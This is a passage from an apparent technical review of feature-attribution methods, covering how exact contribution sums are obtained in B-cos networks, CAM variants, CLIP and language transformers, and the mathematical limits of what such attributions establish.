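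Matching the intermediate layers improves accuracy considerably. With SigLIP2, an image encoder that Google trained on captioned images, matching only the final representation gave an average accuracy of 75.5% over the test datasets. Matching at three depths gave 85.4%, and matching at every layer was no better.

The main results use 15 million photographs. Maser and colleagues measure accuracy by freezing the student and training a linear classifier on its output. On ImageNet, the student of SigLIP2 reached 83.7% and its teacher 84.2%. The student of DINOv3, which Meta trained without labels or captions, reached 83.8% and its teacher 84.3%. In both cases the model was a ViT-B, and plain B-cosification did clearly worse at that size. The size of the gap is uncertain because the paper's tables give different figures. For a ViT-B trained with labels, ALOE leads by 9.2 points in one table and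 3.5 in another.

ALOE needs little data. When trained on 150,000 photographs, 1% of the set, the student of SigLIP2 scored within a point of its teacher, and with 15,000 it scored about 1.4 points lower than the teacher. SigLIP2 was trained on ten billion images, but comparing these figures is slightly unfair because the student could not learn without that teacher.

The ALOE student keeps nearly all of the teacher's information about what is in a picture, but loses somewhat more on tasks that depend on fine position. In one test, models match points between two views of the same room. At the strictest tolerance, the DINOv3 teacher matched 35.9% of the points correctly, the ALOE student 26.5% and the B-cosified model 10.4%. ALOE also keeps the transformer's position vectors, which make its contribution maps slightly incomplete.

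### FaCT: following the sum through concepts

A contribution map shows where the evidence is but not what feature the network detected there. If a map for "volleyball" highlights some players, the reason could be their shirts or their raised arms. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao et al., 2025) splits the sum at an intermediate layer to find out. It inserts a sparse autoencoder into a trained B-cos network without changing the network's weights. The autoencoder is a small network that describes each position in the feature grid with a few entries, called concepts, from a large dictionary. The dictionaries have 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, of which at most 8, 16 or 32 can be active at one position.

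Researchers usually attach such an autoencoder to the side of a network in order to study it. In FaCT the rest of the network receives nothing but the features that the autoencoder rebuilds from the active concepts. Whatever the dictionary fails to capture is lost to the classifier, and so it can't influence the logit behind the explanation's back. Because the remaining layers are dynamic linear, the logit of class $c$ is a sum over concepts,

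$$f_c=\sum_k\sum_{p}\tilde W_{c}(U)_{p,k}\,U_{p,k},$$

where $U_{p,k}$ is the activation of concept $k$ at position $p$ and $\tilde W_c(U)_{p,k}$ is its effective weight. The encoder has no biases, so each activation is in turn a sum over pixels. A reader can go from the logit to a concept and from there to the part of the photograph that set it off. In one example, a concept for yellow in an early layer accounts for 4.3% of the logit for "school bus". All classes share the same dictionary, and a concept for wheels can contribute to the bus as well as to other vehicles.

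The shared dictionary is most useful for explaining mistakes. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues examine a photograph of a basketball game that the network labelled as volleyball. Concepts for balls, jerseys and bare limbs contributed to both the basketball and volleyball logits, while a few other concepts contributed to only one. The pixel maps for the two classes looked too similar to explain the confusion.

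The bottleneck lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than 3% relative to the original B-cos network for the convolutional networks and transformers tested, in addition to any accuracy the B-cos network had already lost. The names of the concepts are also less certain than the sums, because a person or a labelling program has to decide what the images that activate a concept have in common. The labelling program named the concept for limbs "flexible".

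Even a concept that is easy to name may explain little. At one fairly early layer, removing a handful of concepts made the accuracy collapse, and Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found that these concepts contributed to the decision for every image. They belong in the sum, but like the bright edges in the earlier maps, they may do little to explain why the network predicted one class rather than another.

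## Decomposing ordinary trained networks

Researchers designed BagNets and B-cos networks to have readable sums. Several ordinary architectures also contain a usable sum, although nobody planned it as an explanation. In many convolutional classifiers it is at the end, where the last features become a logit, while in transformers it runs through all the layers.

### Class activation mapping

ResNets, DenseNets and GoogLeNet all finish in the same way. The last convolutional layer outputs a stack of feature maps $A^k$, the network averages each map over its $Z$ positions, and a linear layer adds up the averages with one weight $w_k$ per map. Averaging and weighting are both linear, so their order makes no difference:

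$$f(x)=b+\sum_k w_k\Big(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_p A^k_p\Big)=b+\sum_p\Big(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_kA^k_p\Big).$$

The last bracket is the contribution of position $p$. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, named the grid of these contributions a class activation map, or CAM. They set the constant $b$ to 0 because it had little effect on accuracy, so the contributions add up to the whole logit. Computing the map takes one forward pass and no gradients.

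AlexNet and VGG, two older networks, end in several dense layers, which connect every input to every output. Zhou and colleagues replaced these with an averaging step and one linear layer and trained the networks further, which in most cases lowered accuracy by one or two points. They also removed some late layers from GoogLeNet, so its last grid had 14 by 14 positions instead of 7 by 7. GoogLeNet's classification error rose from 31.9% to 35.0%, but its error in locating objects fell from 49.3% to 43.0%.

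A ResNet-50's logit, like a BagNet's, is an average of scores, one from each position, but each score in a ResNet-50 can depend on the whole photograph instead of a small square.

### HiResCAM and Grad-CAM

A network can also skip the averaging and let the linear layer read every position separately. Each weight $w_{k,p}$ then belongs to one map and one position, and the logit is still a sum over positions:

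$$f(x)=b+\sum_p\sum_k w_{k,p}A^k_p .$$

The weight $w_{k,p}$ is also the derivative of the logit with respect to $A^k_p$. HiResCAM (Draelos and Carin, 2020, *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*) therefore multiplies each activation by its derivative and sums the products over the maps. This is Input×Gradient applied to the last feature maps instead of the pixels. Grad-CAM averages each map's derivatives over all positions before multiplying, so its products no longer decompose the logit.

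Suppose a single feature map has the value 3 on the dog and 5 on the lawn, and the linear layer's weights for the two positions are 2 and 0. The logit is 6, and all of it comes from the dog. HiResCAM gives 6 to the dog and 0 to the lawn. Grad-CAM uses the average weight, 1, and gives 3 to the dog and 5 to the lawn. Its scores add up to 8 instead of 6, and the larger score goes to the lawn, which has a weight of 0.

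In a standard ResNet, or any other network that averages its maps just before the linear layer, all the derivatives within a map are equal, so CAM, HiResCAM and Grad-CAM agree, apart from the ReLU that Grad-CAM applies at the end. HiResCAM's guarantee covers only networks with a single linear layer after the convolutions. If several ReLU layers follow the convolutions, HiResCAM's terms and the bias terms still add up to the logit, by an identity that Srinivas and Fleuret proved, but a position again gets no credit for switching a ReLU on or off.

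Draelos and Carin measured how far each method's maps lay from the locations the model used, and found a distance of exactly 0 for HiResCAM in all 20 classes of a photograph collection. That distance is 0 by definition, because they take the terms of the sum as the locations used. Their results on chest scans are more informative. For two lung abnormalities, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall. A doctor could have concluded from the Grad-CAM map that the model was using the wrong organ.

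*CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) reports an experiment that does not depend on a definition of this kind. The last feature maps in the VGG16 network have 14 rows. In a variant of the network, Taimeskhanov and colleagues fixed at 0 all the weights that connect the lower 9 rows to the next layer, so the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, have no influence on any logit. The network still put the correct class among its top five for 87.0% of test photographs, compared with 90.4% without this restriction. They then made pictures with one animal in the bottom strip and another of the same class above it.

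Grad-CAM regularly highlighted the invisible animal. On average, the norm of the part of its map inside the strip was 22.7% of the norm of the whole map. Six other methods that give each feature map a single weight scored between 20% and 52%, and HiResCAM scored 0. But the HiResCAM maps were blank over the bottom 61% of the image, although only the bottom 24% is invisible and the pixels in between do affect the logit.

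### A position in the grid is not a pixel

That blank band comes from the last step of all these methods, in which software stretches the coarse grid to the size of the photograph. Stretching assumes that each position stands for the pixels directly beneath it. The last grid of a ResNet-50 has 7 by 7 positions for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, so each position covers a square 32 pixels wide. Its receptive field, the set of pixels that can affect its value, is far larger. In the masked network, the receptive fields of the visible positions reached down into the band. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that the pixel responsible for a prediction may, in the worst case, lie outside the highlighted area.

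Earlier work found that pixels in the middle of the receptive field have the most influence, and that this influence fades outwards like a bell curve. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) therefore spreads each grid value over the image in that shape. This is more realistic than plain stretching, but it assumes that the influence is centred on the grid value's position.

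In deep networks that assumption may fail. *FAME* (Zhang and Günther, 2026) changed the pixels of an image step by step until the activation at one position approached zero, and recorded which pixels changed most. In a ResNet-101 given an image of a bear, some positions depended on a nearby part such as the head or an ear, and others on the whole body and the background. In the shallowest of the face recognition networks, each position depended mostly on the pixels under it, while in the two deeper ones the top row of the grid depended on the centre of the face. The evidence is a few example images, and the method has its own difficulties as a perturbation method, but the results agree with those from the masked network. CAM shows exactly which positions produced the logit, but only roughly where in the photograph the evidence was.

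### The residual stream

In a vision transformer such as the one in CLIP, the residual stream, a running sum, starts with one vector per image patch and one for the class token, an extra token that belongs to no patch. Each layer first applies attention, which moves information between tokens, and then a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. The model computes its output from the class token's final vector, whereas a language model uses the final vector of the last token in the text.

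Let $u$ be the vector that turns the final state of that token into the logit. The final state is the starting vector plus everything that the layers have added, so the logit is

$$f(x)=u\cdot x^0+\sum_{l}u\cdot \text{attn}^l+\sum_l u\cdot \text{ff}^l .$$

Here $\text{attn}^l$ and $\text{ff}^l$ are what the attention and the feed-forward part of layer $l$ add. The attention part splits further. It consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head adds up contributions from all the tokens:

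$$u\cdot\text{attn}^l=\sum_h\sum_i \alpha^{l,h}_i\;u\cdot W^{l,h}z^{l-1}_i .$$

The attention weight $\alpha^{l,h}_i$ is the share of attention that head $h$ places on token $i$, and $z^{l-1}_i$ is the token's state before the layer. The matrix $W^{l,h}$ is the product of the trained value and output matrices. As Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Weights to Concepts*, the attention weights route information between tokens, and the value-output matrix determines what information moves. If a head extracts "redness" from an apple patch, the attention weight determines how much of it reaches the class token.

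Transformers also normalise each token's state before every layer and usually once more at the end. This involves dividing by the standard deviation. As in B-cos networks, the analyst takes that value from the forward pass and treats it as a constant.

### Taking CLIP's image representation apart

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) applied this sum to CLIP in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*. CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing its vector with the vectors of phrases, so a phrase's vector serves as $u$, and an attribution can be computed for any phrase.

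First they split the image vector by layer and tested which terms mattered by replacing them with their averages over the ImageNet test photographs. Replacing the terms of all the feed-forward layers at once reduced the accuracy of ViT-L, a 24-layer model, from 75.25% to 74.12%. Replacing the early attention terms also did little. Only the last four attention layers had a large direct effect.

They then split the attention terms by head and by token. With $P$ for the matrix that projects the class token into the shared space, each term is a vector

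$$c_{i,l,h}=P\,\alpha^{l,h}_i W^{l,h}z^{l-1}_i .$$

For the ViT-L, which has 16 heads per layer and cuts a photograph into 256 patches, this makes nearly 100,000 terms. One can add them up in two useful ways. Adding over tokens gives the contribution of each head. Adding over layers and heads gives the contribution of each patch, and the product of this vector with the text vector $t$ is the patch's score:

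$$a_i=t\cdot\sum_{l}\sum_{h}c_{i,l,h}.$$

The scores form a heatmap on the grid of patches. Such heatmaps matched hand-drawn outlines of objects better than those from the other methods tested.

The full sum is exact, but the analyst still has to make some choices when turning it into a heatmap. The final normalisation adds a constant vector that belongs to no patch, and Gandelsman and colleagues divide it equally among all the terms. They leave out the feed-forward layers and the class token's attention to itself, because replacing these terms with their averages lowers accuracy only slightly. Before comparing the maps with outlines, they also subtract the average map over all the ImageNet classes, much as Böhle and colleagues subtracted the average logit to remove the bright edges.

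Gandelsman and colleagues labelled each head with the phrases that best described its output, and found heads for shapes, colours, counting and places. The sum over heads let them test these labels by intervening on particular heads. They used the Waterbirds dataset, which pastes water birds and land birds onto backgrounds of water or land, because CLIP often classifies the bird by the background. Replacing the direct contributions of the location heads with averages raised the ViT-L's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background from 47.7% to 72.9%. The best of five attempts at replacing ten random heads raised it to 57.7%, so a good part of the gain may have little to do with the labels. In the largest model, replacing the location heads raised accuracy by only 6 points.

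Some versions of CLIP use a ResNet instead of a transformer, and for these the sum over layers fails. A ResNet also adds each block's output to a running total, but it applies a ReLU after every addition, so the contributions of early blocks do not pass through unchanged. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, use only the last step. This version of CLIP replaces the usual averaging with an attention layer, whose output is a sum over heads $h$ and positions $i$, and also over the neurons $n$ of the last convolutional layer:

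$$M(x)=\sum_n\sum_h\sum_i \alpha^h_i\,z_{i,n}\,W^h_n .$$

Here $M(x)$ is the image vector, $z_{i,n}$ is the activation of neuron $n$ at position $i$, and $W^h_n$ is the row of the head's matrix for that neuron. Pairs of one neuron and one head were simpler than neurons alone. Reducing every pair to a single direction in the shared space left accuracy at 70.7%, while doing the same to whole neurons lowered it to 66.9%. For example, one neuron responds to butterflies in general, but its path through one head responds mostly to butterflies on clothing. However, the positions come from a deep convolutional grid, so the problem with receptive fields applies here too.

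### What the direct sum leaves out

As in B-cos transformers, the sum holds the attention weights fixed at their values for the given input. If a patch with the caption "my dog" makes a head attend to a blurry brown shape next to it, everything the head then adds is attributed to the shape rather than the caption.

The sum also covers only direct effects, as Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge. A feed-forward layer in the middle of the network may contribute very little directly to the final projection, yet produce information that later attention layers use. Replacing its direct term with an average leaves that information intact, so the small loss of accuracy does not show that the layer is unimportant. Likewise, a patch's state by layer 20 contains information from many other patches, but the direct sum credits all of it to that patch's position. This is a serious problem in a language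 model, because the state at one word's position may hold a summary of the whole sentence.

### Carrying the sum back to the input tokens

Javier Ferrando and colleagues introduced ALTI-Logit in 2023 to trace the terms further back in language models. It starts from the direct contribution $g^l_j$ that attention layer $l$ makes to the logit through position $j$. Then it estimates what share $M^{l-1}_{jk}$ of the state at position $j$ came from input token $k$, and divides the contribution accordingly:

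$$a_k=\sum_l\sum_j g^l_j\,M^{l-1}_{jk}.$$

In each layer, an attention block's output at one position is a sum of vectors from the positions it attends to. The closer one of these vectors is to the whole output, the larger its share. Multiplying the tables of shares for successive layers gives the shares of the original tokens. The calculation leaves out feed-forward layers because they do not move information between tokens.

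The approximation is to apply a word's single share to everything that a state contains. Suppose the state at some position is the vector $(2,5)$, with $(2,0)$ from the word "not" and $(0,5)$ from "good", and the logit depends only on the first number. The state contributes 2 to the logit, all of it from "not". ALTI's distance measure gives "not" a share of 2/7 and "good" a share of 5/7, so "good" is credited with about 1.43 of the 2, even though it added nothing to the logit.

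DecompX, which Ali Modarressi and colleagues also published in 2023, avoids this by writing every token's state as a sum of vectors, one per input token, and keeping those vectors separate as they pass through the network. In the example, it would give 2 to "not" and 0 to "good". It holds the attention weights fixed, which makes the attention layers linear, so each vector passes through them independently. For normalisation, it also treats the standard deviation of the whole state as a constant.

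At the nonlinearity in the feed-forward layers, DecompX multiplies each part of a neuron's input by the ratio of the neuron's output to its total input. If the parts are $3$ and $-1$, which sum to $2$, and the neuron outputs $1.95$, DecompX multiplies each part by $0.975$. The parts still add up to the output, but the factor depends on all of them together, and nothing in the network requires scaling them equally. Biases don't belong to any token, so DecompX needs another rule to distribute them. It also carries the parts through the final classifier, which gives each token a score for each class.

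### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights are much easier to obtain than any of these sums, but the weight $\alpha_i$ is only one factor of a token's term in the sum, $\alpha_i\,u\cdot Wz_i$. A token with an attention weight of 0.9 contributes nothing if $Wz_i$ is at right angles to $u$, and a token with a weight of 0.1 can then supply the whole logit. A token can also lower the logit, although its attention weight is never negative. In 2020, Goro Kobayashi and colleagues found that many heads in BERT gave most of their attention to separator tokens whose value vectors were so short that they added almost nothing to the sum.

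The argument in the literature began a year earlier, over recurrent networks, a different kind of model that reads a text word by word, with a single attention layer on top. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace reported that attention weights agreed only weakly with gradients and with the effect of leaving words out. They could also shuffle the weights, or find very different ones, and often get nearly the same prediction. They argued that if two incompatible sets of weights lead to the same answer, neither can be the reason for it.

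Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected first that Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights for one input at a time and left the rest of the network unchanged, so no trained model had produced those weights. They instead trained complete models to give the same predictions with different attention, which was harder. On some datasets, a model with attention fixed to be uniform did about as well as the original, so attention was not needed there and the shuffling experiment could show little. They also used the weights from each model to guide a simpler classifier that processed words one by one. The original weights helped it more than those from the models trained to have different attention, which suggests that the original weights contain information about which words matter. They also argued that an explanation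 can be useful without being the only possible one.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. Wiegreffe and Pinter made a good case that attention weights are informative, and Jain and Wallace made a good case that nobody should treat them as the only possible explanation of a prediction. For attribution, the formula shows only that the weights alone do not add up to the logit. They are even further from doing so in a transformer with many layers and heads than in the networks that both papers studied.

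### Methods in which the analyst chooses the split

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, also gives scores that add up. It passes the logit backwards layer by layer, and each neuron divides what it receives among its inputs according to a rule the analyst chooses. The total stays the same, apart from what biases and a small stabilising constant absorb.

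*Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which recasts such methods as a game between two players, gives the general form of one family of rules. A neuron divides $\alpha$ times its amount among the inputs that raised it and $-\beta$ times its amount among those that lowered it, with $\alpha-\beta=1$ so that the total is unchanged. Suppose a neuron receives $+3$ and $-1$ and has $2$ to pass on. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, the two inputs get $2$ and $0$. With $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$, they get $4$ and $-2$. The simplest rule divides in proportion to the signed inputs and gives $3$ and $-1$. All three splits add up to $2$, so completeness is not a basis for choosing between them.

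The simplest rule is also close to the methods above. With a small stabilising constant, it is called ε-LRP, and Draelos and Carin cite an earlier result that it equals Input×Gradient with the derivative of each nonlinearity replaced by the ratio of its output to its input. DecompX uses the same ratio in its feed-forward layers, so it also belongs near the border. Most of its sum comes from the network, but its designers chose how to treat the nonlinearities and biases.

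For transformers, some LRP rules hold the attention weights fixed and pass all relevance through the value path. AttnLRP, which Reduan Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, also passes relevance through the calculation of the weights, so the caption that directed attention to the brown shape can get some credit. To do this, it has to divide the relevance of each product of attention weight and value between the two factors, and it gives each half. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values from a zero reference divide $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$ in the same way. The equal split is a reasonable convention, but it is not part of the network's computation. More complete tracing also does not always sharpen a map. *Playing the Network Backward* reports that, in a vision transformer, sending the full gradient through the attention block instead of using only the value path lowered a measure of localisation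 from 0.711 to 0.624.

DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar and colleagues, divides the change in the logit between two inputs instead of the logit's value. The analyst chooses a reference input, runs the network on it and on the actual input, and passes the change in the logit back through the network. At each neuron, DeepLIFT's simpler rule multiplies by the ratio of the change in output to the change in input. In the "or" function $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_1-x_2)$, going from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ takes the ReLU's input from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0. The ratio is ½, so each input gets 0.5, whereas in the network's own sum the whole output came from the constant.

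Shrikumar and colleagues also proposed a second rule, which treats the positive and negative changes at each neuron separately. The two rules can disagree even on the same network, input and reference. For example, a network can compute $\min(x_1,x_2)$ as $x_1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$. At the point $(1,3)$, with a reference of zero, the simpler rule gives 1 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$, matching the values of the two terms in the network's own sum. The second rule gives each input ½, as Shapley values do.

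## What mathematical arguments establish

The simplest argument for model-inherent attribution is that its contributions sum exactly to the model's output, so they should identify the evidence more accurately than estimates can. ReLU networks without biases are a good test of this argument because several post-hoc methods also give exact sums for these networks.

### Exactness is not enough

Input×Gradient is complete on these networks because doubling the input doubles the output, as Srinivas and Fleuret point out. A weighted sum without a constant has this property and so does a ReLU, so a stack of them has it as well, and $f(kx)=k\,f(x)$ for any positive $k$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $k$ and setting $k=1$ gives

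$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}=f(x).$$

The terms on the left are the Input×Gradient scores.

On bias-free ReLU networks, Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline gives the same scores as gradient × input, and so does ε-LRP, as *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) shows. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that ε-LRP differs from the chain rule only in replacing the activation function's derivative with the ratio of its output to its input. For a ReLU, both are 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off. DeepLIFT's simpler rule uses the same ratio if the reference is zero. All of these methods would locate evidence well on bias-free ReLU networks if exactness were enough to do so.

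An experiment by Böhle and colleagues suggests that exactness alone does not make a contribution map localise well. Their small CIFAR-10 networks with MaxOut have no biases, and with $B=1$ they are piecewise linear, like ReLU networks. The contribution map is exact at every value of $B$, but the localisation score, measured on mosaics of images from different classes, was significantly higher for larger $B$. The network with $B=1$ reached 93.5% accuracy, so poor training does not explain its lower score.

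An exact sum can mislead when it contains large terms that cancel. Suppose a picture has one dog pixel with value 5 and two lawn pixels with value 4 each, and the network's weights for them are 1, 10 and −10. The contributions are 5, 40 and −40, and the logit is 5. The lawn has no net effect, but it receives 40 of the 45 units of positive attribution, so the localisation score is 11% even though every term is correct. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so large opposite weights on them do little harm to the logit, and training puts little pressure on the network to remove them.

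### What alignment adds

The B-cos unit penalizes this kind of cancellation by shrinking its output. With $B=2$ and weights proportional to $(1,10,-10)$, a unit that receives $(5,4,4)$ outputs about 0.016. With the same input, a unit that puts all its weight on the dog pixel outputs 3.3, and scaling up the first unit's weights cannot make up the difference.

In their case for alignment, Böhle and colleagues prove that each unit's output is bounded and that the layers collapse exactly into one matrix. They expect, but do not prove, that training will align this matrix with the relevant parts of the image. A loss that rewards large logits should push the weights towards alignment, but their argument does not establish how far. A useful network must stay well short of the bound, because the units that receive the same patch could all reach it only if they had the same weights.

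The bound also doesn't distinguish the dog from the lawn. Weights aligned with the whole input $(5,4,4)$ give the largest possible output, about 7.5, of which 3.3 comes from the dog and 4.2 from the lawn, so the localisation score is only 44%. The training data should keep the lawn out of the map, because lawns also appear behind cats and footballs, where the loss penalises a high logit for "dog". If nearly all the lawns in the training set had dogs on them, the weights could align with grass, and a map that highlighted the grass would be correct. In practice, the B-cos networks that highlighted the borders of every image had aligned with something unhelpful.

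Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, extend the method to networks that process graphs, such as molecules, and separate the two properties in the same way. They observe that ReLU networks allow a similar exact rewriting, but that the resulting weights do not in general have an alignment interpretation. The claim that B-cos maps locate evidence better therefore rests on experiments with trained networks, and the theorems give only a reason to expect it.

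### Completeness leaves the choice open

The choice between complete attributions is not limited to the rules of LRP. Srinivas and Fleuret give a function of two inputs on which it is easy to see:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\begin{cases}x_1+3x_2 & \text{if both are at most } 1\\ 3x_1+x_2 & \text{if both exceed } 1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

At $(4,4)$ the output is 16, and at $(1.5,1.5)$ it is 6. With a reference of zero, three methods divide these outputs as follows.

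| Method | Scores at $(4,4)$ | Scores at $(1.5,1.5)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 12 and 4 | 4.5 and 1.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 10 and 6 | 2.5 and 3.5 |
| Shapley values | 8 and 8 | 3 and 3 |

All three are complete at both points. No ReLU network computes this function exactly, because it is discontinuous, but a small one can compute $\min(x_1,x_2)$, which led to the same kind of disagreement.

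Integrated Gradients ranks $x_1$ above $x_2$ at one of the two points and below it at the other, although the same formula, $3x_1+x_2$, applies at both. Srinivas and Fleuret find this counterintuitive and prove that it is hard to avoid. In general, no attribution map can both account for the whole output and depend only on the linear function that holds around the input. A linear function of $n$ inputs has $n$ weights and a constant, but the map contains only $n$ numbers. Without biases, the constant is zero and the conflict disappears, which is one reason to remove them.

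Sundararajan and colleagues tried to narrow the choice with further requirements. An input that the function ignores should score 0, the attributions of a weighted sum of two networks should be the weighted sum of their attributions, and two networks with the same output for every input should receive the same attributions. Together with completeness, these requirements leave only the path methods, one for each path from the reference to the input. Requiring equal scores for inputs that play identical roles singles out the straight line. But an average over several paths, such as Shapley values, can also meet all the requirements.

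Model-inherent attributions can differ between networks that compute the same function. For example, one dynamic linear model can compute the product $x_1x_2$ by using $x_1$ as the weight on $x_2$, and another by using $x_2$ as the weight on $x_1$. At $(2,3)$, the first model attributes 0 to $x_1$ and 6 to $x_2$, while the second attributes 6 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$. Both pairs of attributions sum exactly to the output. Attention is also a product of this kind, and methods that hold the attention weights fixed give all the credit to the other factor. Sundararajan and colleagues criticise DeepLIFT and LRP for this kind of dependence on unimportant details of a network. The criticism is strong when attributions are meant to explain how the output depends on the input, but weaker when they are meant to explain how a particular network arrived at its answer, because those details are then part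 of the explanation.

Attribution methods often disagree in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey trace such disagreements to how each method defines absence and to its choice of reference, path, perturbations and rule for passing scores back through the layers. A dynamic linear model avoids these choices, but its designers still have to decide which factor of a product counts as the weight.

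### When the model uses a feature that says nothing about the label

In 2014 Stefan Haufe and colleagues described a case in which the usual methods agree and the answer can still mislead. Let the label $y$ be 1 or −1, let $x_2$ be pure noise, and let $x_1=y+x_2$. The model

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1-x_2$$

removes the noise and recovers the label every time. At $(4,3)$ the output is 1, and the exact contributions are +4 and −3. The derivatives are 1 and −1, so Input×Gradient gives the same scores. Replacing $x_1$ with 0 lowers the output by 4, and replacing $x_2$ with 0 raises it by 3, so occlusion agrees too, as do Integrated Gradients and Shapley values from zero.

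Knowing only that $x_2=3$ gives no information about the label, but the model still needs $x_2$ because $x_1=4$ could mean a label of 1 with noise of 3 or a label of −1 with noise of 5. Features like $x_2$ are called suppressor variables. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, restate the example with the sign of the noise reversed and add a medical one. If a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, and normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model will use age to correct the blood pressure reading. Lighting and weather could play the same role in photographs. The weight on a suppressor can be very large. In a related example where noise affects both features, if the noise is ten times as strong in $x_1$ as in $x_2$ and the correlation between the two is 0.9, the best linear classifier gives $x_2$ nine times the weight of $x_1$.

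Haufe and colleagues propose that an attribution method should score a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. Gradients, LRP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can all violate this condition. They conclude that comparing a model's heatmap with an expert's knowledge is not a straightforward way to check the model. A high score for gender, for example, may mean that the model is removing the influence of gender from another feature. They extend the criticism to models that people regard as interpretable by design. The example $x_1-x_2$ supports this, since it is a very simple model.

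The scores +4 and −3 are faithful to the model, but whether they are also the right answer depends on which definition of evidence one uses. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) defines the correct attribution as the smallest set of features that keeps all the information about the label and leaves none in the rest. $x_2$ is evidence under this definition, because $x_1$ alone does not keep all the information, but is not evidence under the definition used by Haufe and colleagues.

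Böhle and colleagues present alignment partly as an answer to this problem, because aligned weights should represent the class and ignore distractors. Alignment only partly solves it. A B-cos unit with $B=2$ and weights proportional to $(1,-1)$ outputs only 0.1 out of a possible 5 at $(4,3)$, so training may favor other weights. But the unit's output still has the right sign for every input, and its contributions, 0.4 and −0.3, have the same proportions as before. If training turns the weights away from $x_2$, the map better meets Haufe and colleagues' standard, but the unit can no longer remove the noise.

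### What an attribution cannot predict

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that two inferences people often make from attribution scores are unreliable for a large group of methods: that a positive score means increasing the feature would raise the output, and that a score of zero means the feature does not matter.

The problem arises even with a single input $x$. Suppose its reference value is 0 and its actual value is 2. One model outputs $x$. Another rises from 0 with slope 3 until $x=1$, then falls with slope 1. Both models output 0 at the reference and 2 at the actual value, so any complete method gives the input a score of 2 in both cases. Yet a small increase in $x$ from 2 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

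The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, are both complete and linear. Bilodeau and colleagues make two further assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the reference inputs lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
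- The class of possible models is rich enough. For any behaviour the user wants to test for, it includes models that behave that way near the input and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere.

Under these assumptions, for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model has both. A user who knows only the score and must decide between two behaviours, such as rising and falling, can therefore do no better than guess. More precisely, the worst-case rates of correct decisions under the two behaviours add up to at most 1, which a coin toss achieves. Limiting how steep the models can be does not change this. The theorem does not apply to linear models, which are not rich enough, and their attributions are sufficient to decide between the two behaviours.

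The theorem concerns what a score can guarantee across a whole class of models, and scores might be more reliable on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all, within a tenth of the feature's range. Integrated Gradients and SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but for single pixels every method was close to guessing.

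The proposed alternative is to query the model directly. In one calculation, a user wants to know whether a 5% change in ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark, can move the output by more than 1%. If the output never changes faster than the input, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect this sensitivity more than 90% of the time, with no false positives.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result for much simpler functions, with only one group of correlated features, and recommends scoring groups of features instead. The models in the proof by Bilodeau and colleagues need only two linear pieces outside the neighbourhood in question, although *Sum-of-Parts* describes their theorem as being about models with many linear pieces.

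### Whether the theorem reaches models restricted by design

Bilodeau and colleagues do not discuss B-cos networks, but their assumptions partly answer whether their theorem applies to them. A bias-free ReLU network with one positive input can only compute a straight line from the origin, so its output can't rise and then fall. With more inputs, dividing an Input×Gradient score by the input's value gives the derivative, unless the value is 0. A complete attribution on these networks therefore shows how the output responds to very small changes, and the theorem does not apply.

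For images, removing the biases may not restrict the model class enough to avoid this result. B-cos networks read each colour value $r$ together with $1-r$, and the two always add up to 1. A ReLU network that reads both can use their sum as a constant, so it can compute functions that rise and fall even without bias parameters.

The theorem doesn't carry over directly to B-cos units. Their contribution maps depend on how the network computes its function, so they may not be linear in the required sense, and applying the theorem would also require a separate proof that the class of models is rich enough. Inferring a feature's effect on the output from its contribution can still be a mistake. For example, the B-cos unit with weights $(1,0)$ gives $x_2$ a contribution of 0 at $(3,4)$, but lowering $x_2$ raises the output.

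These mathematical arguments do not establish where in an image the evidence for a prediction is. An attribution map can correctly show that the logit for "dog" came from the part of the image containing the dog, without showing whether brightening one of the dog's pixels would raise that logit.

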